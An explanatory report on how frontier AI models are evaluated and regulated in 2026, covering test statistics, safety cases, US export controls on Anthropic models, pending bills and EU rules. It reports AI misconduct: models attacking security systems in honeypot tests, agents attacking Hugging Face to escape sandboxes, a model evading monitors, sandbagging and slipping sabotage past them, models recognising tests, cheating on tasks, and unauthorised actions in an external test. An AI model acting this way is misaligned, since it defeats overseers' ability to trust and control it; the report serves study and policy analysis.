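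Anthropic made two announcements in November. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, says the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy just before selling shares to the public. Shortly after the sale, Amodei postponed pre-training, usually the first stage of making a new model, from November to January. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that he called this a precaution, not a response to any incident, and that the company might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

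### How much a clean test proves

OpenAI based its judgment that Astra was safe enough to release partly on a test built around the July incident. The test added "honeypots" to the hardest ExploitGym tasks, giving models tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took such an opportunity in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but Astra's score of zero means little without the number of trials, which the announcement did not give.

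Suppose that a model misbehaves in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without misbehaving is

(1 − p)^n

By the usual convention, a clean record rules out a failure rate p with 95% confidence if the probability of a clean record at that rate is less than 5%. Setting that probability equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible. It is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

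| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about 0.0001% | 1 |

After 300 clean trials, a 1% failure rate is barely plausible. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 about once in 20 attempts, and one that fails 0.5% of the time would do so more than once in five. If Astra faced 50 honeypots, its true failure rate could be as high as about 6%.

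The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If a developer runs 30 scenarios ten times each and the model tends to do the same thing each time it meets a given scenario, the 300 trials provide little more evidence than 30 would. And the rule covers only situations like those in the test. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own employees' coding work, a far larger and more natural sample. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, which is good evidence of improvement but also shows that the rate is not zero.

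A high refusal rate may not stop an attacker who keeps trying. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, and Astra also has filters and account monitoring in addition to its refusals. To find out whether these safeguards are enough, a developer has to test them together against people who are allowed to keep trying.

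Tests of ability can underestimate a model. Breaking into a browser during a test shows that a model has that skill, but failing doesn't show that it lacks it, because the testers may not have got the best out of the model. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

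A test result can depend heavily on what the testers count as success. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Its 2026 figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. Counting a cheated task as a failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have completed the task honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't use. METR had also warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. If a framework required extra safeguards at 40 hours, Sol would fall well below or well above that threshold depending on the scoring rule.

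In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's own research threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### Models that can recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use, which developers no longer take for granted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommended in September that developers track how often models recognise tests and set limits beyond which work must stop.

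A model may behave well in tests it recognises because it has learned that certain artificial situations call for its best behaviour, even if it has no plan to deceive. Either way, if it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 2,700 out of 3,000, only the other 300 trials are evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. With no failures, the highest plausible failure rate is then about 1%, not 0.1%. If it recognises all 3,000, even a perfect record gives no such evidence. Honeypots are especially exposed to this problem, since an obvious trap tests only whether the model can spot it.

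Developers rely partly on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI found this less dependable with Astra than with Sol, because Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected and could sometimes get acts of sabotage past them. OpenAI points out that these results come mainly from tests where it told the model to hide, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall. Both claims may well be right, but the evasion results are a reason to trust evaluations and monitoring somewhat less, and the claim about rule-breaking depends on both.

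Realistic tests drawn from actual use would help, as would methods that examine a model's internal activity instead of its words. OpenAI's monitors already include detectors of that kind. Monitoring a model after release provides evidence that testing before release cannot, but that evidence may come too late to prevent a catastrophic harm.

### What a safety case adds

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases, and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* proposed in 2024 that AI developers use them too, both for their own decisions and for regulators. Unlike a list of test scores, a safety case has to explain why the evidence shows that the system is safe, so critics can challenge a particular step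 in the reasoning.

Anthropic's August Risk Report makes eight main claims in its argument about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Among them are that the models are unlikely to be highly capable of acting in secret, that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that the company would probably catch several kinds of misbehaviour or limit the damage. The report gives evidence for each claim, then lists limitations.

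Such an argument can fail if its parts are less independent than they look. If three layers of protection each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in 1,000 times. Adding a 2% chance of a single problem that defeats them all, such as a model that recognises tests and has learned how the monitors work, raises the chance of total failure to about 2.1%. That is roughly twenty times as high, and improving any one layer will barely change it. Someone reviewing a safety case should therefore spend less time on each layer's score and more on weaknesses the layers share.

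A safety case can also omit a danger. Before July, an argument that OpenAI's hacking evaluations were safe might have relied on the sandboxes and never considered hundreds of agents working together to escape them. Anthropic's seventh claim, that its list of threats is sufficient, is probably the hardest of the eight to test, because the evidence against it would be a threat nobody had thought of.

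A team that writes the case for releasing its own model will look harder for supporting evidence than for objections, and it may not notice. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, review the assessment and included the review in its report. Such a review may catch errors, but it isn't independent, and Anthropic warns in its policy that future AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety.

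In September, OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. Nobody has a theory of how frontier models fail that compares with what engineers know about how metal fails, so for now an AI safety case is better at exposing weak reasoning than at establishing that disaster is unlikely.

### Companies as their own judges

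The Michael Dukakis Institute makes the main objection in a commentary on Astra, which says that "Critical" is "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". The institute concedes that OpenAI disclosed unusually well, including facts against its own interest, but complains that nobody outside can tell whether the rating matches any other company's.

It can be hard to establish even who does the assessing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, the month of the Hugging Face incident. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, records OpenAI's reply that the team still exists. Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its biological-weapons filters better than all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company designed the comparison,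 ran it and declared success almost three months early. The claim may be true, but a company that assesses its own work will have some trouble persuading others of the result.

The more serious charge is that companies can drop a commitment when it starts to hurt them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 (February 2026) replaced this commitment with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument for safety, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. These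 conditions may never be met, because several companies are close together at the frontier.

Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If careful developers stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace, and the others would lose their chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. This is a reasonable argument against an open-ended halt by one company. It is a much weaker reason to release a particular model, because a rival's poor safeguards excuse a developer's own only if the rival's model is about as dangerous and just as available. Every developer can also make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic itself says the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

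The policy provides some protection against abuse of this argument by requiring the board and the trust to approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the risks competitors already create. Anthropic must also publish its comparison with those competitors. GovAI concludes that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep, though it thinks the overall effect depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how others react. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that many people had relied on the old promise when they made important decisions. GovAI is probably right that a company should replace a promise it no longer intends to keep with an honest account of its constraints, but Zvi's point concerns how much others should rely on the company's next promise.

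The pauses of 2026 are some evidence that developers will hold back their own models. OpenAI delayed valuable training runs, and Anthropic postponed its next model even though no pledge required it to and, by its own account, nothing had gone wrong. But each company decided for itself how long to pause and when it was safe to resume.

Outside review could make those decisions easier to trust, depending on when it happens. Anthropic's policy requires external review of a Risk Report only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms. However, they receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, after the chief executive has approved it, and have 30 days to respond, so a model could be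 in use before they finish. Anthropic wants to move the review earlier but has not committed to it.

Embedded evaluators could solve the timing problem. These are outside experts who work inside a company and see models and tests as they develop, instead of receiving a finished report. Amodei committed Anthropic to them in September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could count the trials behind a score of zero, see which tests the company ran and which it left out, and ask to repeat the ones that mattered. They would also depend on the company for access and perhaps for pay, which is the "soft pressure" that METR's staff member described to California's senators. The arrangement would work only if they could choose their own tests and publish unfavourable results without permission, and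 the company could not dismiss them for doing so. Even then, the company could release a model over their objections unless they also had the power to block it.

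## Can the United States government stop a model from being released?

No American law requires a developer to get federal approval before releasing an AI model, and President Trump stated in his order on the subject that it creates no such requirement. But ten days after he signed it, his administration forced two of Anthropic's models off the market. It used a power that Congress granted to control exports, and no court has decided whether this use was lawful.

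### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Much of it concerns defending government computers, but Section 3 covers new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects military networks, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government select these partners together, and early access is meant to help the partners protect critical infrastructure.

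The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

A further clause provides that nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Officials can't get licensing power from the order itself, but they keep every power they already had under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

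The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. Storing sensitive details about models on federal systems could also attract attackers. And because the test measures hacking, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking might never be covered.

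### The framework that nobody published

Officials had until 1 August to turn the order into a working framework. On 4 August they discussed the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, but they did not plan to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who heard about those meetings.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework excludes open-weight models and covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either of those criteria. Several officials share responsibility for the review and encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

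The limit on employees may be the most important part. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing, long before any public release. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that many earlier proposals ignored internal use. But if companies submit only finished models, their employees may already have been using those models for months.

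Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, wants a civilian agency to run the reviews in public. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, according to Conner.

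Thierer is right about the pressure on companies. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. In July he told a House committee that his office had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of developers that bypassed the order's voluntary process (S&P Global, 2026). But the procedure is less like licensing. An applicant for a licence usually knows what it has to prove and eventually gets a decision, whereas a developer in this system may not know the criteria for its review and can't be sure what will happen if it ignores the result.

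A later agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not give the government power to block a release. Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed it on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. In an essay for the Cato Institute, Londono complains that nobody knows which agency judges whether companies keep their commitments, or what would count as breaking them.

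### The June letters to Anthropic

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, effective immediately, to have a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5, which it had just released to the public, or to a related model, Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

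The cause was a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found the jailbreak and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration about it. Kessler would not confirm this, and told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The administration also claimed that Anthropic had not taken the concerns seriously.

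Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique was to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws. This had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities.

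Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it wasn't alone in doubting the danger. A Cato Institute commentary cites Katie Moussouris, who runs a cybersecurity firm, as saying that such information is far more useful to defenders than to attackers. The government has not published evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. The evidence that Mythos 5 itself deserved caution was stronger. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model with internet access and with key safety filters switched off, and the model took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The test shows what Mythos 5 might do without its safeguards, but it doesn't show that the June jailbreak had removed them.

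Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June in a second letter, which Axios described in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The same day, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The order to Anthropic may have made other companies more willing to accept such requests.

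On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security problems proactively and to work with the government on protocols for releasing such models, among other things. Axios had found it unclear how Anthropic dealt with the original concern, so other developers could learn little about how to avoid a similar letter.

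### Is access to a model an export?

The 12 June letter was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler confirmed that they did no such review here and said none was required.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the department's two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

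The second ground fits the letter badly, because a Canadian accountant needed the same licence as a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the worry about foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but found no precedent for using that worry to control every foreigner's access.

Both grounds also depend on whether letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the export regulations, a "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code.

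BIS itself had taken a similar view of other software. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred. In 2016 it explained that merely potential access to technology was not a release. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks that authority now. That inference is reasonable but inconclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt.

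Commerce's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability this way, access may give away some of the underlying technology. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* counters by comparing distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can partly do this, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. Distillation also takes a great many questions, so it would justify limits on bulk use better than a ban on every foreign user.

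Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that some of a model's answers could be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a controlled item. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But the letter controlled the models as a whole and did not identify any such answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS instead publish the technical characteristics that make a model subject to export controls. Developers would then know the rule in advance, though BIS would still have to show that remote access was an export.

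Even if Commerce wins this argument, export law is an indirect way to block a release. The law did not prohibit Anthropic from serving American citizens, who lost access because the company couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. A developer with reliable nationality checks could have kept its American customers.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion asked the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcement, The Next Web (2026) reported. In its complaint, Legion argued that the directive went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

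Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of the firm's lawyers said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, so the government's legal theory remains untested in court. Another suspension could also end before a court rules. Emil Michael, a senior official on the White House's AI task force, has said the administration would probably use export controls again against a company that did not cooperate.

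### What Congress might do instead

Several proposals would define federal oversight more clearly, but most would not let an official block a release. The table compares them with OpenAI's June 2026 plan.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they would have to show | If the reviewer is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | No one before release | Nothing, since developers disclose and undergo audits without needing approval | No approval to wait for |
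| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through recommendations that developers must generally carry out | A review of the model's ability to assist serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Release can go ahead |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | A serious incident involving a system already on offer | No review before release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The federal government | An imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | Not reported |
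| OpenAI's blueprint | No one | Nothing, since the evaluation is compulsory but cannot block release | Release can go ahead |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among its sponsors. The bill's duties increase with the developer's size and include risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill grew out of a longer June draft that would have required the largest developers to hire licensed auditors every six months. The maximum penalty in that draft was $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fines that large could deter a company from hiding a bad test result, but a company that disclosed the result could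 still release the model.

The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closest to a licence. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. MeriTalk reports that the agency would have 30 days to review the model, with a possible 30-day extension.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would apply to incidents after a system is in use. Companies would have to report incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If others use the system, it must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous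 year. A newly released model would have no earnings from the previous year, so the bill would not cover it during its first months on sale unless regulators counted its predecessors' revenue.

Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill probably would not have covered that attack either. It excludes incidents in structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The attack began in a test with an unreleased model.

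Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system escaping human control. The risk would also have to be imminent and meet a test based on the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The June draft behind the FRONTIER Act used the same figures to define the risks that developers must plan for.

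Whether the government could block a release depends heavily on how a court would read "imminent". Suppose a model had a 1% chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that killed 10,000 people. The expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, twice the number in the draft, but nobody could point to an attack that was about to happen. If the government had to identify one, it could rarely block a model before release. A rule based on a model's tested abilities would be easier to apply, though it would also stop some models that nobody would misuse in that way.

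The rule for late reviews matters almost as much. Khan (2026) observes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that if developers can release a model once the deadline passes, the review requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to finish on time. If five developers each released a model every three months and each review took 30 days, the agency would have fewer than two reviews under way on average. If each model also had four substantial modifications that needed separate reviews, the average would rise to about eight. An agency that could handle only two at a time would then let most models through unexamined. The opposite rule, under which a missed deadline meant refusal, would let the government block a model by failing to hire enough reviewers.

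By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan had since revised the bill to let states keep stricter laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November, and the American AI Security Act had gone to two House committees. Anthropic's proposal was only a draft that the company had shown to lawmakers.

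Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is short of the two-thirds majorities (290 and 67 if every member votes) needed to override a veto, so a new power to block releases would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

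### What the states require

States have moved faster than Congress, though not towards licensing. California's SB 53, now in force, lets companies design their own methods of managing severe risks but requires them to publish the evidence and report serious safety incidents. Public bodies can check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the aim is to produce evidence for later policy, because legislators who act too early might entrench bad rules. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach.

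None of the three laws lets the state refuse a release, but they can affect one indirectly. A large developer in California can face a penalty for breaking its own published safety framework, so a promise not to release a certain kind of model has some legal weight. The risk of a penalty also gives developers a reason to promise less or to word their promises vaguely. The recent proposal for emergency shutdown orders in California would go much further than SB 53.

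The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped states from adding new duties in the areas it covers. Khan warns that overriding state laws before a federal agency has working tests and standards could leave a period with no functioning rules. Trahan's revision would reduce that danger by leaving stricter state laws in place.

### Free speech and arbitrary power

EFF, a digital-rights group, compares controls on AI models to the export controls on encryption software that it fought in court in the 1990s. Those cases helped establish that code is speech under the First Amendment. On this view, a government that stops people from using a model interferes with their access to ideas and with the developer's freedom to share its work.

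The comparison works best for a developer that publishes its code or weights, and Fable's customers received neither. This creates some tension between the two main objections to the June letter. The argument that access is not an export depends on users receiving only a service, while the argument that code is speech is strongest when they receive code. Legion got around this by arguing that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some emergency economic controls.

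A rule that blocks a model because it can attack hospital computers also has a purpose unrelated to anyone's opinions, and courts usually treat such rules more leniently than rules aimed at particular ideas. Londono fears that officials will punish a company for its model's opinions. Congress could make that harder by limiting any power to block models to a short list of physical dangers and requiring evidence of them.

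The objection to arbitrary power applies whether or not a model counts as speech. Londono objects that the government can withdraw a model without meeting a published standard or explaining itself, and that the company cannot then challenge the decision in court. The last claim is too strong, since Legion was able to file a lawsuit. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. A challenger must show that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution, which is much harder than showing that they misjudged the evidence.

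Members of both parties have raised similar concerns. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies instead of public rules for all of them. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

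Officials could reasonably say that they had to act fast in June and could not describe a working jailbreak in public. That would justify a short emergency order with secret evidence, but not keeping the standards for routine reviews secret. De Mooy pointed out that the government published standards of that kind for encryption.

Such standards would have to allow for imperfect safeguards. Anthropic argues that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything, and Reddie agrees that nobody can yet build a useful model that is impossible to misuse. Officials would need to decide how broad a jailbreak must be, and how much it must add to what attackers can already do, to justify a recall. Congress could let them suspend a model on that basis as quickly as the government wanted to in June, but require them to defend the decision within days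 at a hearing where the developer could respond before a judge.

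## What must a model satisfy to enter the European or the Chinese market?

The European Union and China both have written rules for bringing AI to market. In the EU, a developer can release a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) without prior approval, but the authorities can later order the developer to withdraw it. In China, a company must test a chatbot and file the results with the internet regulator before offering it to the public.

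### Uses that Europe bans

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, requires evidence before sale for high-risk uses, and imposes duties on the developers of general-purpose models. One product can fall under all three sets of rules. Since August 2026, chatbots have also had to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Most AI products face none of these requirements. While preparing the Act, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would be unregulated.

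The banned uses include some forms of social scoring, predictive policing based only on profiling, and systems that read employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A further ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

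The Omnibus, a set of amendments reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), newly bans apps designed to undress people in images. A provider also breaks the law if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from its system without significant technical changes, and it has not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. An ordinary photo editor could therefore be illegal to sell unless it has good filters.

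### Which systems need an outside assessor

A system can be high-risk because of what it does in one of eight sensitive areas, such as hiring, education or migration, or because it is part of a product that European law already regulates, such as a medical device. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must manage its risks, check its training data, make it keep logs, write technical documentation and ensure that people can oversee it. The provider then carries out or commissions a conformity assessment, signs a declaration that the system complies, and adds the CE marking. Most systems in the sensitive areas must also be registered in an EU database.

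The table shows who carries out the assessment and includes general-purpose models for comparison. The rows on high-risk systems follow the guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment*. A notified body is an independent assessor that a national authority has designated.

| What the company supplies | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| A system for hiring, education, essential services, policing, migration, courts or critical infrastructure | The provider |
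| A biometric system, if the provider applied official European standards | The provider |
| A biometric system, if it did not apply such standards or none exist | A notified body |
| AI in a regulated product | Whoever the existing law on that product requires, which may be a notified body |
| A general-purpose model | The developer, with outside evaluators for some of the most advanced models |

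A company that sells software for screening job applicants can therefore assess it, declare it lawful and attach the CE marking before any outsider has seen it. A false declaration exposes the company to fines.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive areas, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The European Commission said it proposed the delay because countries had been slow to designate authorities and assessors, and the technical standards weren't ready.

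The delay will have effects beyond 2027 because a system already on sale when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A company could launch hiring software in November 2027 and avoid a conformity assessment for as long as it made no significant design changes. Few AI companies leave a product unchanged for long, but the rule gives them a reason to put off improvements.

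### General-purpose models and the 10^25 threshold

As a rough test, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The basic duties for such a model are to document it for authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from part of these duties, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

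Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model has the necessary "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of one. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations and so just cross the line. In 2025 the European Commission put the cost of such a training run in the tens of millions. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California's vetoed SB 1047.

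A developer whose model meets the compute threshold can contest its classification as a systemic-risk model by showing that its capabilities don't pose such a risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. This could include a small but capable model like o1-mini.

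The developer of a systemic-risk model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers the developer must consider, including weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

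Officials and analysts disagree about whether outsiders must test these models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has called the use of external experts an obligation under the Act. But CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of laws by an American think tank, finds no such requirement in the Act's text. The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to demonstrate compliance, probably explains the disagreement. It calls for independent evaluations, with exceptions. A developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other adequate way, and could try to do so without an outside evaluator.

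### What the Commission can do to a model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. Under *Article 91* it can demand documents and other information. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model, appoint independent experts and request access to source code. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can prompt such an evaluation by raising an alert.

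*Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a developer fix a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also accept a developer's promises to reduce a risk and make them legally binding.

No general-purpose model has to wait for an evaluation before its release in the EU. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes a power to evaluate models before release, which makes the system sound more like licensing than it is.

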